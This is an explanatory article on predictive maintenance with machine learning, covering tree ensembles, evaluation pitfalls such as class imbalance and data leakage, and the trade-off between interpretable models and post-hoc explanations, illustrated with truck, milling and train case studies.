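# Interpretable machine learning for predictive maintenance: what interpretability adds and what it costs

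## What a predictive maintenance alert is and what it means to explain one

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when data indicate a coming failure, rather than on a fixed schedule or after a breakdown. Factories use it for pumps, bearings and milling machines, and transport operators use it for trucks and trains. *The Bridge Between Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Maintenance in Industry 4.0* (Arez, Navas and Gaspar, 2026) takes its definition from the European standard EN 13306:2021, in which engineers repeatedly assess a machine's condition by monitoring relevant parameters, to predict its degradation and choose the best time to intervene.

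Modern plants produce more sensor readings than people can check by hand, so a machine-learning model usually monitors them. The system issues an alert when the model's output indicates that a machine is likely to fail within a stated time. Arez and colleagues reviewed 123 studies and found that the most common model was the random forest, used in 30% of them. A random forest is a tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees. Tree ensembles have a reputation for being both accurate and interpretable, but how well they deserve it depends on what an alert is for and what counts as explaining one.

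### When to repair a machine

In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) distinguish three maintenance strategies. Reactive maintenance means repairing a machine after it fails. This uses each part's full life but causes unplanned stops and sometimes damages neighbouring parts. Preventive maintenance means replacing parts at fixed intervals, which engineers calculate from statistics on many machines of the same type. At ArcelorMittal Poland's rolling mills, for example, crews change the work rolls, the cylinders that press steel strip thinner, after a set mileage or time. Each pair lasts less than a day and reconditioning is expensive, so changing rolls too early wastes money and reduces production. A predictive system would instead estimate the wear on the pair in use and leave it in place until it is nearly worn out.

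The same paper distinguishes between anomalies, faults and failures. An anomaly is any significant departure from normal running. A fault is a departure beyond what the machine's specification permits, and a failure is a fault that permanently stops the machine from doing its job. A pump that runs warm on a hot afternoon has an anomaly, one with a cracked seal has a fault, and one that can no longer move water has failed. An alert is most useful after the seal cracks but before the pump stops working.

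### From sensor reading to work order

Pashami and colleagues follow one machine, the compressed-air unit on Metro do Porto's EuroTram trains in Portugal, along most of this path. It supplies air to four systems, including the suspension that keeps the carriage level however many passengers get on. The unit has no backup, so when it fails the operator has to withdraw the train at once.

Engineers reviewed the unit's history of faults to decide what to measure and where. They then fitted the units on two trains with eight sensors for pressure, temperature and electric current, and took eight digital signals directly from the control unit. The system records a reading every second and sends the readings to a server every five minutes. Collection began on 12 March 2020.

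On the server runs a neural network trained only on examples of normal running. It compresses each set of readings and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the readings that went in and the ones that came out:

$$re = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *x* is an input and *ŷ* is its reconstruction. The error stays small for readings like those in the training data. The system raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold.

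This alarm alone doesn't show a technician where to look. A second model therefore runs alongside the network and learns if–then rules that predict the size of the error from the readings. One rule predicts an error of about 219 when digital signal 7 exceeds 2,258, while four of the other five rules that Pashami and colleagues print predict an error of about 2. High values of that signal mean the oil is low, so the rule points to an oil leak at the compressor's motor. Other rules point to an air leak after the pneumatic control panel, or to valves that open while the compressor is running to fill its tanks.

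A technician would then check the oil, and a planner would decide whether the train can finish the day, find the part and a free bay, and write the work order. The Porto alarm gives the planner no date because it detects a departure from normal and does not forecast. For a wind turbine, the planner would also need transport to the site and weather that allows work on the tower. A mistake at this stage can make even a correct alarm useless. *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* (Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023), a short paper from the same research project, warns that in transport an imprecise explanation can lead a maintenance team to leave the faulty part unrepaired, but it does not report how often this happens.

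### What the model predicts

Most forecasts of failure take one of two forms. The first, a failure class, puts the machine into one of a few categories. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) classifies pumps as normal, early warning or critical. The simplest version has two categories, failure or no failure within a set period, which engineers call the prediction horizon. One project on the air systems of city buses used a horizon of three months. To train such a model, engineers label readings from the three months before a breakdown as faulty and failure-free readings as healthy.

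Remaining useful life (RUL) is the predicted time or number of cycles before a component fails. Choosing a horizon turns an RUL estimate into a failure class. If the estimate is 20 days and the horizon is 30, the machine gets an alert. The estimate is more informative to a planner than the class, but it is harder to check, since engineers must wait until the component fails to learn how far off it was. Identical machines under similar conditions can also wear at quite different rates. Of the studies that Arez and colleagues reviewed, 32% aimed to predict failures, 16% to estimate RUL, and 22% to detect existing faults.

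Whatever form the output takes, a short horizon may leave no time to order a replacement part, while a long one produces alerts for machines with plenty of life left.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Dimidov et al. (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X in Heavy-Duty Scania Trucks*, trained a tree ensemble on real fleet data to predict the failure of a single part. Their model sorts each truck into one of five classes, from 0 (no failure near) to 4 (failure imminent). Merging classes 1 to 4 into "failure near" gives these counts for the 5,045 trucks in the test set:

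| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Failure near | 128 | 14 |
| No failure near | 3,147 | 1,756 |

Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real failures, here 128 of 3,275, or 3.9%. Recall is the share of real failures that the model catches, here 128 of 142, or 90%. The other 3,147 alerts are false alarms, and a workshop might inspect each of those trucks unnecessarily. Accuracy is the share of all trucks that the model classifies correctly, here 37%.

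A program that never issued an alert would be 97% accurate, because only 142 of the trucks were close to failure, but it would miss all 142. Accuracy is therefore misleading when failures are rare. Arez and colleagues call it "misleading if used alone", yet it was the most common measure in the studies they sampled, used by 40% of them, compared with 32% for recall and 30% for precision.

The model's precision of 3.9% is a modest gain over the 2.8% that would come from sending every truck to the workshop. It flags about 65% of the trucks to catch 90% of the failures. It also put 73 of the 82 less urgent failures into the most urgent class, so a planner would have little idea which trucks can wait. Even so, Dimidov et al. achieved the lowest cost of the four results they compare, 37,733 against 39,123 for the next best, because the scoring assigns a much higher cost to a missed failure than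 to an unnecessary check.

### Interpretable models and explained models

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read. One example is a decision tree with a dozen branches, because a technician can follow a pump's readings down the branches to the output. Another is an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) found that SHAP was by far the most widely used post-hoc method. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to credit each input with a share of a single prediction.

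Researchers disagree about whether tree ensembles are interpretable. Pashami and colleagues list random forests alongside deep networks as models that a developer cannot interpret. Arez and colleagues say random forests offer "a good trade-off of accuracy and interpretability" because engineers can rank their inputs and draw their trees. By the definition above, Pashami and colleagues have the stronger case. Anyone can read one small tree, but a forest combines many trees, and a ranking of inputs doesn't show how the forest reached a particular output.

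Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, like the chart in which Dimidov et al. rank the inputs that matter most to their truck model. A local explanation describes one prediction, which is what a workshop with one truck on the ramp needs. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a study of dairy-processing equipment, gives a local explanation by breaking down the prediction for a single record into SHAP values. A negative value there means that the input moved this prediction towards "normal", though it is easy to misread as meaning that the input makes the model less accurate. The Porto rules provide both kinds of explanation, since the full set describes the alarm system and the rule that fired describes one alarm.

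Explaining a model, globally or locally, is not the same as explaining the machine. Pashami and colleagues imagine a factory whose faults in the year of data collection all happened in winter. A model trained on that data could rely on the ambient temperature, and a correct explanation of its alerts would then name the temperature. A data scientist would learn from this that the model may miss the same fault in summer, but a technician would not learn what to repair.

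### Who wants an explanation, and for what decision

Four groups come up again and again, and each has a different decision to make.

- A data scientist decides whether to put the model into service or retrain it, and so wants to know which inputs it relies on and whether they make physical sense.
- A reliability engineer decides on changes to the design, the way operators run the machine or the placement of sensors. The useful explanation here covers many failures and shows what makes a component wear out early.
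- A technician decides which part to open first. If the alert on a truck came from an engine temperature outside its permitted range, the cooling system is a sensible start.
- A planner or fleet manager decides when to take the machine out of service. This person needs to know what the estimate already includes, because an RUL that ignores next month's heavier loads is too optimistic.

Pashami and colleagues add company lawyers to the list, who may want to assess liability after a dangerous failure. These groups have little use for an explanation while the machine runs normally.

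There is some evidence that different readers judge the same explanation differently. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models in Manufacturing* (2026), developers and workers rated explanations for clarity, structure and usefulness. Developers gave higher and more uniform ratings than workers, and undefined technical terms confused some workers. These ratings are opinions about the text and do not show whether either group would have made better decisions with it.

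### How the field formed

Early expert systems such as MYCIN, which used more than 600 handwritten rules to support physicians, could show the reasoning behind their recommendations. Most models that learn from data cannot do this, so maintenance researchers began to borrow explanation methods from the wider field of explainable AI (XAI).

In a 2023 position paper, Pashami and colleagues tried to set an agenda for research on explainable predictive maintenance. Their main complaint is that most of this research stops at feature importance, a score for how much each input matters, and that such explanations are "rarely helpful in practice". A score does not show how severe a fault is or how to plan a complicated repair. They ask for more evaluation with people, using measures that fit each group's competence and goals. They also want more honest comparisons between interpretable models and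 explained ones, because they find too few. Their four industrial cases illustrate the argument but do not test it in these ways.

In a 2024 survey, Cummins and colleagues found 6,932 articles in four databases and kept 102 case studies, excluding, among others, 34 articles that mentioned an explanation method but showed no output from it. In the studies they kept, they found wide agreement on how to measure a model's predictions but far less attention to measuring its explanations. Many explanations were not aimed at any audience except, implicitly, the model's own designer. In one exception, a study of water pumping, 80% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the system. In another, on diagnosing vehicle faults, the researchers surveyed users recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. But stated trust is weak evidence of good decisions,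 and online workers are a poor substitute for mechanics. Cummins and colleagues recommend that researchers first name the audience and then test the explanation on an adequate sample of it.

*Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (Risqi et al., 2025) reviews 63 journal articles, dated 2019 to early 2025, on systems in manufacturing, energy and transport that keep a person involved in the decision. Risqi et al. found little empirical work on whether generative AI makes these systems more usable or trustworthy, and they urge designers to fit explanations to the workflow and cognitive needs of maintenance staff. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much a well-fitted explanation improves a repair. Evidence from the wider field is also limited, since over 90% of the studies that Arez and colleagues reviewed report only technical measures, and figures for downtime or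 money saved are scarce.

### The claim

*AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* makes the usual case for tree ensembles in maintenance, concluding that adaptive monitoring and ensemble models together can create a "robust and interpretable predictive maintenance system". Statements like this tend to combine three separate claims.

Two tree ensembles, random forest and XGBoost, classified the three pump states almost perfectly. But the researchers produced the labels by applying adaptive thresholds to the sensor data, and such labels can make a model look more accurate than it is. In the dairy study, XGBoost classified all 258 test records correctly because the label was itself a threshold on one of the model's inputs.

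Another assumption is that engineers can explain an ensemble faithfully, meaning that the explanation matches what the model does. Cummins and colleagues describe an experiment on neural networks, rather than ensembles, in which SHAP and another method, LIME, gave differing explanations across the architectures tested. The experiment doesn't settle which method, if either, a technician should believe.

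The last claim is that explanations help people act. *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning* (2025) describes a six-step workflow that runs from cleaning the data through training and choosing a model to SHAP analysis and charts, but none of the steps involves showing the charts to a technician. Dimidov et al. write that engineers and fleet managers need the reasoning behind each maintenance suggestion to trust it, which is plausible, but their results are costs and error counts. Testing the claim requires comparing how maintenance staff act with and without explanations.

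## Training and testing a tree ensemble on sensor data

Before comparing staff with and without explanations, a plant needs a model whose alerts are worth explaining. To build one, engineers turn sensor readings into inputs, fit the trees, set the score that triggers an alert, and test the result on data not used for training. A mistake at any of these steps also affects the explanations.

### A milling dataset with written failure rules

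Researchers often practise on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020), a table of 10,000 simulated milling operations. S. Matzka simulated the data because real maintenance records are hard to obtain and even harder to publish. Each row gives the product's quality grade (low, medium or high), the air temperature, the process temperature, the rotational speed, the torque (turning force) and the minutes of tool wear. A label records whether the machine failed during that operation.

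The documentation sets out the rules that produce the failures:

| Cause | Rule | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Heat dissipation | Process less than 8.6 K warmer than the air, and speed below 1,380 rpm | 115 |
| Power | Torque × speed below 3,500 W or above 9,000 W | 95 |
| Overstrain | Tool wear × torque above 11,000 min·Nm (low grade), 12,000 (medium) or 13,000 (high) | 98 |
| Tool wear | Tool reaches a randomly chosen age of 200 to 240 minutes and breaks before replacement | 51 |
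| Random | 0.1% chance, whatever the readings | 5 |

These counts add up to 364, which is more than the number of failed rows, because one operation can break several rules at once. Su and Tseng (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Benchmarking Framework for Machine Learning and Tree-Based Ensembles*, report that about 3.4% of rows failed, or roughly 339.

Tool-wear and random failures limit what any model can achieve on this table. When a tool reached its chosen age, the generator randomly either replaced it (69 cases) or let it fail (51 cases). No reading separates the two groups, so a model must either miss some of those failures or raise false alarms. The label also describes the same moment as the readings, so a model trained on it recognises a failure condition in the current operation rather than forecasting a future one.

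### From one tree to an ensemble

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. For the heat rule, a tree could first test whether the speed is below 1,380 rpm and, if so, whether the process is less than 8.6 K warmer than the air. A row that meets both conditions reaches a leaf (the end of a branch) that predicts failure.

Nobody types these tests in. The training algorithm tries every input and every possible cut-off, and keeps the cut that best separates failures from healthy rows. A common yardstick is Gini impurity, which for two classes equals

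$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of failures in a group. It is 0 when all the rows in a group belong to one class and 0.5 when the group is an even mix. Suppose 100 rows include 10 failures, so the impurity is 0.18. A cut at 1,380 rpm might put 9 failures among 20 slow rows and leave 1 among 80 fast ones. The impurities of the two groups are then 0.495 and 0.025, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.119. The algorithm compares this drop of 0.061 with the drop from every other cut, takes the largest, and repeats the search inside each branch.

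A tree that keeps growing can fit every training row, including chance patterns, and changing a few rows may change many of its cuts. A random forest reduces this instability by training many different trees. Each tree trains on its own random sample of rows, drawn with replacement, and at each cut the algorithm considers only a random subset of the inputs. The forest outputs the most common class among its trees, or the average of their probabilities. Because the trees make different errors, many of the errors cancel out.

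Gradient boosting instead builds the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects what the earlier ones got wrong:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta f_m(x)$$

Here *F* is the running prediction, *f* is the newest tree and *η* is the learning rate, a fraction that keeps each correction small. Suppose an engine has 100 cycles left and the initial estimate is 80, so the error is 20. The next tree is trained to predict that error. If it does so perfectly, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 82, and the following tree is trained on the remaining error of 18. If every tree predicted its error perfectly, the error would shrink to about 2.4 cycles after 20 trees. For a yes-or-no output, the algorithm builds up a score in the same way and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 at the end.

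XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are three widely used programs for gradient boosting. XGBoost adds a penalty for complicated trees to the error it minimises, which discourages it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The resulting model is still large. Su and Tseng's XGBoost model used 200 trees of up to six levels, which allows 12,800 leaves.

### Turning signals into features

Each test in a tree compares one input with one fixed value. This works for the speed limit in the heat rule, but the power rule depends on torque multiplied by speed. With only the two raw readings, a tree has to approximate a curved boundary in many small steps. If an engineer adds the product as a computed input, called a feature, two tests are enough.

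Su and Tseng expanded the six original inputs to twelve in this way. They took the difference between process and air temperature, and the product of wear and torque. They also computed the approximate spindle power in kilowatts from the torque τ and the speed *N* in revolutions per minute:

$$P = \frac{\tau N}{9550}$$

A torque of 40 Nm at 1,500 rpm gives a power of 6.3 kW, well inside the safe band. The other added features include the ratio of speed to torque, and the average and standard deviation of tool wear over 50 consecutive rows. Averaging over a window smooths out noise and can reveal a slow drift that a single reading would not show.

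All four models that Su and Tseng tested improved with the new features on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They attribute the gain to the engineering knowledge behind the features. But the temperature difference, the power and the wear–torque product are the same quantities that the dataset's failure rules use. Engineers at real plants rarely know the failure rules in advance, so the gain on this dataset is weak evidence of a similar gain elsewhere.

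They also ranked the inputs by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Torque scored highest at 0.0469, followed by spindle power at 0.0446, and the product grade scored zero. The grade matters because it sets the overstrain limit, but the measure scores each input alone and can miss one that matters only in combination with others.

Data from real fleets need more processing. The truck study by Dimidov and colleagues mostly uses running totals, such as how often a signal has fallen within a given range over the truck's life. For engine speed, a program could count the readings below 1,400 rpm and those above. Dimidov and colleagues repaired sudden drops in these totals, which can follow a sensor error or a software update, and then kept only the latest reading from each truck. This gives one row per truck, so training takes little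 compute. But as they acknowledge, the model gets no information about how the signals changed over time and can miss a sudden deterioration.

### When failures are rare

An 80% share of the milling table contains about 271 failures and 7,729 healthy rows. A training algorithm that treats every row alike can make few errors while mostly ignoring the failures. One remedy is to use class weights, which multiply the penalty for an error on a failure row. The multiplier here could perhaps be about 28, the ratio of healthy rows to failures.

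Another is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which creates artificial failures. It picks a failure row *x* and a similar failure row *x′*, and places a new one at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda (x' - x), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

SMOTE's usual setting adds artificial failures until there are as many failures as healthy rows, which here would mean adding about 7,460 to the 271 real ones. Su and Tseng set the test rows aside before applying SMOTE, which kept rows interpolated from test failures out of the training set.

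The artificial rows SMOTE creates may not make physical sense. Suppose one failure occurs at 12 Nm and 2,600 rpm, where the power is too low at 3.3 kW, and another at 68 Nm and 1,350 rpm, where it is too high at 9.6 kW. A row halfway between them would have 40 Nm and 1,975 rpm, which gives a safe 8.3 kW, but SMOTE would label it a failure. It would also average the power column separately and enter 6.4 kW, which doesn't match the row's torque and speed. SMOTE joins near neighbours, so it is unlikely to combine rows this far apart, but smaller versions of both errors can occur.

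Both remedies distort the model's probabilities. A model trained on equal numbers of failures and healthy rows behaves as if half of all operations failed. If *s* is its score and *π* the real share of failures, the corrected probability *p* follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With failures at 3.4%, a score of 0.5 means a 3.4% chance of failure. A score of 0.9 means about a 24% chance, so a planner who reads it as 90% would badly overestimate the risk. The chance reaches 50% only at a score near 0.97. The correction is approximate for SMOTE, because artificial rows change what the failure data look like as well as the number of failures.

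The last choice is the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Programs commonly use 0.5, but that value has no particular merit when failures are rare. If a missed failure costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, an alert is worthwhile when the true probability of failure exceeds *A*/(*A* + *M*). Engineers should set the threshold on a validation set, separate from the training and test rows, because tuning it on the test rows makes the test results look better than they should.

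### Counting the errors on 2,000 test rows

Su and Tseng tested their models on 2,000 randomly chosen rows, keeping the share of failures the same as in the whole table. That makes about 68 failures, and all four recall figures match a whole number of failures out of 68, which confirms the count. XGBoost's recall of 0.853 means it caught 58 failures and missed 10.

The number of false alarms is harder to determine because the published figures are inconsistent. An accuracy of 0.978 implies 44 errors, and subtracting the 10 missed failures leaves 34 false alarms. But a precision of 0.439 implies 58/0.439 = 132 alerts, of which 74 are false. The published F1 of 0.580 also fits 74 false alarms, whereas 34 would give 0.725. Three of the four measures are therefore consistent with 74, so the accuracy is probably a mistake. The random forest's precision, recall and F1 are also consistent with one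 another but not with its accuracy of 0.986.

Recomputing the counts from precision and recall gives:

| Model | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy from counts | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 61 | 7 | 247 | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Random forest | 57 | 11 | 33 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| XGBoost | 58 | 10 | 74 | 95.8% | 97.8% |

The accuracy published for XGBoost matches the accuracy calculated from the forest's counts, so a mix-up between table rows may explain part of the confusion. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, caught the most failures but raised about four false alarms for every correct one.

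XGBoost caught one more failure than the forest but raised 41 more false alarms. Su and Tseng nevertheless rate its maintenance cost as low and the forest's as moderate. They recommend XGBoost for real-time use, partly because it takes 0.35 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 2.51 for the forest. That difference hardly matters for a tool that lasts more than 200 minutes. Based on these counts, the forest is the better choice unless one missed failure costs more than 41 false alarms.

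Both ensembles may have little room to improve in recall. Tool-wear and random failures make up 56 of the 364 recorded causes, so about ten of the 68 test failures should be ones that no reading can predict. This is a guess, because Su and Tseng do not break down the misses by cause.

### Splitting by machine and by time

A random split does little harm on the milling table, where most failures depend only on the readings in their own row. On a real machine, however, successive readings are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training rows into the test set. Engineers call this leakage because the model benefits during testing from information it would lack in service.

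*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) distinguishes two forms of leakage in bearing data. Segment-level leakage occurs when pieces of one recording fall on both sides of the split, and bearing-level leakage when the training and test sets share a physical bearing. Either way, a model can score well by memorising the signature of a particular bearing without learning what a fault looks like. Testing on a different load or speed, which researchers often assume is enough, can still leave the same bearing in both sets. Assigning each bearing to only one set is safer, though careless data collection can still leave misleading patterns.

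*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a direct test, using a neural network instead of trees. The researchers trained the same design on the same raw data and changed only how they split it. Reported accuracy on bearing faults varied by about 78 percentage points. In one of the flawed versions, they cut the signal into overlapping windows, with neighbouring windows sharing all but one reading, and then shuffled them. When they kept blocks of about 90 rows together, accuracy averaged 30% and ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the random seed, which they attribute to the small amount of data. A sound split can thus give a lower and much less stable score.

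The right way to split the data into training and test sets depends on where the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tabular data, distinguishes a grouped split, which keeps all rows from one source together, from a temporal split, in which every test row is later than the training rows. A manufacturer selling a model to new customers should test on unseen machines, while an operator using it on the same fleet next year should test on later dates. In two grouped datasets from the study, switching to a random split changed both the scores and which models performed best.

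Estimates of remaining useful life are especially vulnerable, because each cycle of an engine's life supplies a training row that closely resembles the next. *Interpretable ensemble remaining useful life prediction enables dynamic maintenance scheduling* (Özcan, 2025) uses C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated records of aircraft engines running to failure. On the simplest of its four subsets, an average of LightGBM and CatBoost had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 6.62 cycles, against 10.61 for the best earlier result in the comparison. Özcan's scheduler requests maintenance when the estimate falls to 15 cycles or fewer, a threshold chosen for illustration.

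Özcan then retested the individual models on data split by group and time, with a gap of ten cycles between training and test data. LightGBM's average error rose from 5 cycles to 85, compared with 57 for always predicting the training average. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average of the test data, fell from 0.989 to −27.5. Errors that large make a 15-cycle trigger useless. Özcan concludes that the models need features that better capture change over time. The split itself may explain part of the drop in performance, because early cycles have long remaining lives and late cycles short ones, and tree ensembles extrapolate poorly beyond the values in their training data.

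The headline RMSE of 6.62 is also hard to reconcile with the ensemble's RUL score, a second measure where lower is better and the penalty grows exponentially with the error. Özcan's ensemble scored 2,951, while the eleven earlier methods, all with a higher RMSE, scored between 169 and 675. The subset has 100 test engines, and the usual test makes one forecast for each. With an RMSE of 6.62, the squared errors of 100 forecasts add up to about 4,380. Even if a single engine accounted for all of that, with an error of 66 cycles, the score would be only about 850. The RMSE and the score therefore cannot both describe 100 forecasts, and the comparison with earlier methods is probably not like for like.

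### What happens on real trucks

In the truck data, each truck belongs to only one of the training, validation and test sets, which prevents leakage between vehicles. The data are also real, and the results are much less tidy than those on the milling table. The XGBoost model that Dimidov and colleagues chose assigned the most urgent class to 51 of the 60 test trucks that were about to fail, but also to 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy ones.

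The scoring scheme explains much of this. Calling a healthy truck most urgent costs 10 points, while calling a truck on the verge of failure healthy costs 500. By the threshold rule above, an alert pays once the chance of imminent failure exceeds about 2%. The scheme makes it possible to price two policies that need no model at all:

| Policy | Cost on the test set |
|---|---|
| Call every truck healthy | 56,100 |
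| Call every truck most urgent | 49,671 |
| XGBoost | 37,733 |

Treating every truck as urgent would cost 49,671. XGBoost reduces that cost by 24%, and false alarms on healthy trucks make up 82% of what remains. One of the three earlier methods in the comparison has a listed cost of exactly 49,671, which suggests that it flagged every truck.

XGBoost's lead over the earlier methods depends on the configuration. Dimidov and colleagues ran ten configurations of each kind of ensemble, and the XGBoost versions had an average test cost of 39,140, almost the same as the best earlier method, a neural network, at 39,123. Their CatBoost model had a test cost of 36,724, lower than that of the chosen XGBoost model. They were still right to report XGBoost, because it had the lower cost on the validation set, and choosing a model by its test score is also a form of leakage.

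The model had memorised much of its training data. It correctly classified all 262 of the less urgent failures on the training trucks but only 1 of 82 on the test trucks. Imminent failures also made up 8.5% of the training rows but 1.2% of the test rows, so the model probably overestimates the risk of imminent failure, much as it would after oversampling. Dimidov and colleagues concede that the many false positives turn the policy back into a kind of preventive maintenance.

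### Do tree ensembles still lead?

Gradient-boosted trees were long the default for data in tables. The main alternatives are now pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on many artificial tables. The user supplies rows with known outcomes along with the new rows, and the network predicts the new rows' outcomes without further training.

On small, well-behaved tables, these models now outperform trees. The company Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that its model beat every other method, including tuned and combined versions of the usual tree programs, on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Prior Labs sells access to its models, but *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also found that TabPFN beat XGBoost. TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 classification datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.010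 to 0.047.

In the medical tests of *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on tables about diabetes and heart disease, but XGBoost scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records, with 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other.

*Beyond IID* helps explain the pattern. At least one pretrained model matched or beat the best conventional model on 70% of 142 datasets. Tuned trees and ordinary neural networks stayed ahead on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows, the only two properties that still mattered in a statistical analysis that accounted for the others. Two of the researchers had helped to build TabPFN, so a result that limits the claims for TabPFN deserves some weight.

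In September 2026 Prior Labs narrowed the gap with a new model. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it ranks first overall on the same benchmark and matches the best conventional models on grouped and temporal data up to 100,000 rows. Tuned neural networks still lead on the full grouped, temporal and large sets. On some grouped datasets, Prior Labs let its models use the group identifier, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes, so the comparison there is not quite even.

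For maintenance data, the best choice of model depends on the table's size and structure. A pretrained model would probably match or beat XGBoost on the milling data, which have 10,000 rows and a random split. The truck data, with one row per vehicle and 23,550 training rows, are also in the size range where pretrained models are competitive, but Dimidov and colleagues trained only boosted trees. Raw sensor logs can be much larger, since a unit that records every second, as on the Porto trains, passes 100,000 rows in little more than a day. Their rows also come from a few machines over time. Tuned conventional models remain the safer choice for such logs, though the strongest of them on the recent benchmarks are often neural networks rather than trees.

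Accuracy is only part of the decision. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, so a plant that switches to it can no longer even draw the individual trees.

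## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained ensemble

A plant that wants reasons for its alerts can either keep a tree ensemble and explain it with a separate method, or train a model that people can read directly. The choice depends mainly on how much less accurate the readable model is.

### Models that people can read

In logistic regression, the weighted sum of the inputs gives the logarithm of the odds of failure. If the weight on torque is 0.1, ten more newton-metres multiply the odds by about 2.7, whatever the other readings are. As an input increases, a single weight can only raise the odds or only lower them, so it cannot express the milling table's power rule, under which both too little and too much power cause failure.

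A small decision tree can express that rule with two cuts. The usual training algorithm chooses one cut at a time and never goes back, which can leave the tree larger than it needs to be. An optimal sparse tree comes from a search over whole trees. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the quantity to minimise:

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training rows}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

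Here *n* is the number of training rows, and size can be measured as the number of leaves. With λ at 0.01, the search adds a leaf only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On 8,000 milling rows, the leaf must correct at least 80 predictions. Only about 78 of the 8,000 rows are overstrain failures, so the search would not add even a leaf that caught them all. When failures are rare, engineers need a much smaller λ or a heavier penalty for missed failures.

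A rule list is a series of if–then statements, and the first one that applies decides the output. For the milling machine, the first rule could issue an alert if the process is less than 8.6 K warmer than the air and the speed is below 1,380 rpm. If that rule doesn't apply, the second could issue an alert if the power is below 3,500 W. Rudin's example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It has three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, and an algorithm called CORELS found it in under a minute. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

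### How an explainable boosting machine works

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve, so the effect of an input can rise, level off or reverse. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves by gradient boosting. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation at Microsoft. Its formula is

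$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here β₀ is a constant, each *f* with one index is a curve for one input, and each *f* with two indices is a table for a selected pair of inputs. For a yes-or-no output, *g* converts the probability of failure into log-odds.

The training loop differs from ordinary boosting in what each tree may use:

1. Start with every curve at zero.
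2. Take one input, such as torque, and fit a small tree to the current errors, allowing cuts on torque only.
3. Multiply the tree's output by a very small learning rate and add it to the torque curve.
4. Move on to the next input, and keep going round all the inputs for thousands of rounds.
5. When the curves are finished, rank the pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each could remove, and boost a table for each of the best pairs.

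The software repeats the training on random samples of the data and averages the results. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds and a learning rate of 0.01 for the best accuracy. With a learning rate this small, the order of the inputs hardly matters, and the model divides the effect among closely related inputs, such as the milling machine's two temperatures, instead of attributing it all to the first one.

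To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per curve or table and adds them. Suppose the constant is −4.0 and a milling operation gets +2.1 for its torque, +1.2 for its tool wear, +1.5 for the two together and −0.3 for everything else. The total is 0.5, which converts to a 62% chance of failure. A technician can see the whole calculation in these numbers, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

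### The argument for using only interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions when they could use interpretable ones. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or is a trade secret. Boosted trees and random forests are black boxes of the first kind.

Her main claim is that an interpretable model is not necessarily less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful columns, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well after careful preparation. Her best evidence comes from a maintenance project she worked on, which aimed to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid using trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%.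 The large gains, whose size she does not report, came when the team could read a model, spot errors in the data and correct them. The most accurate predictors were simple models with meaningful inputs.

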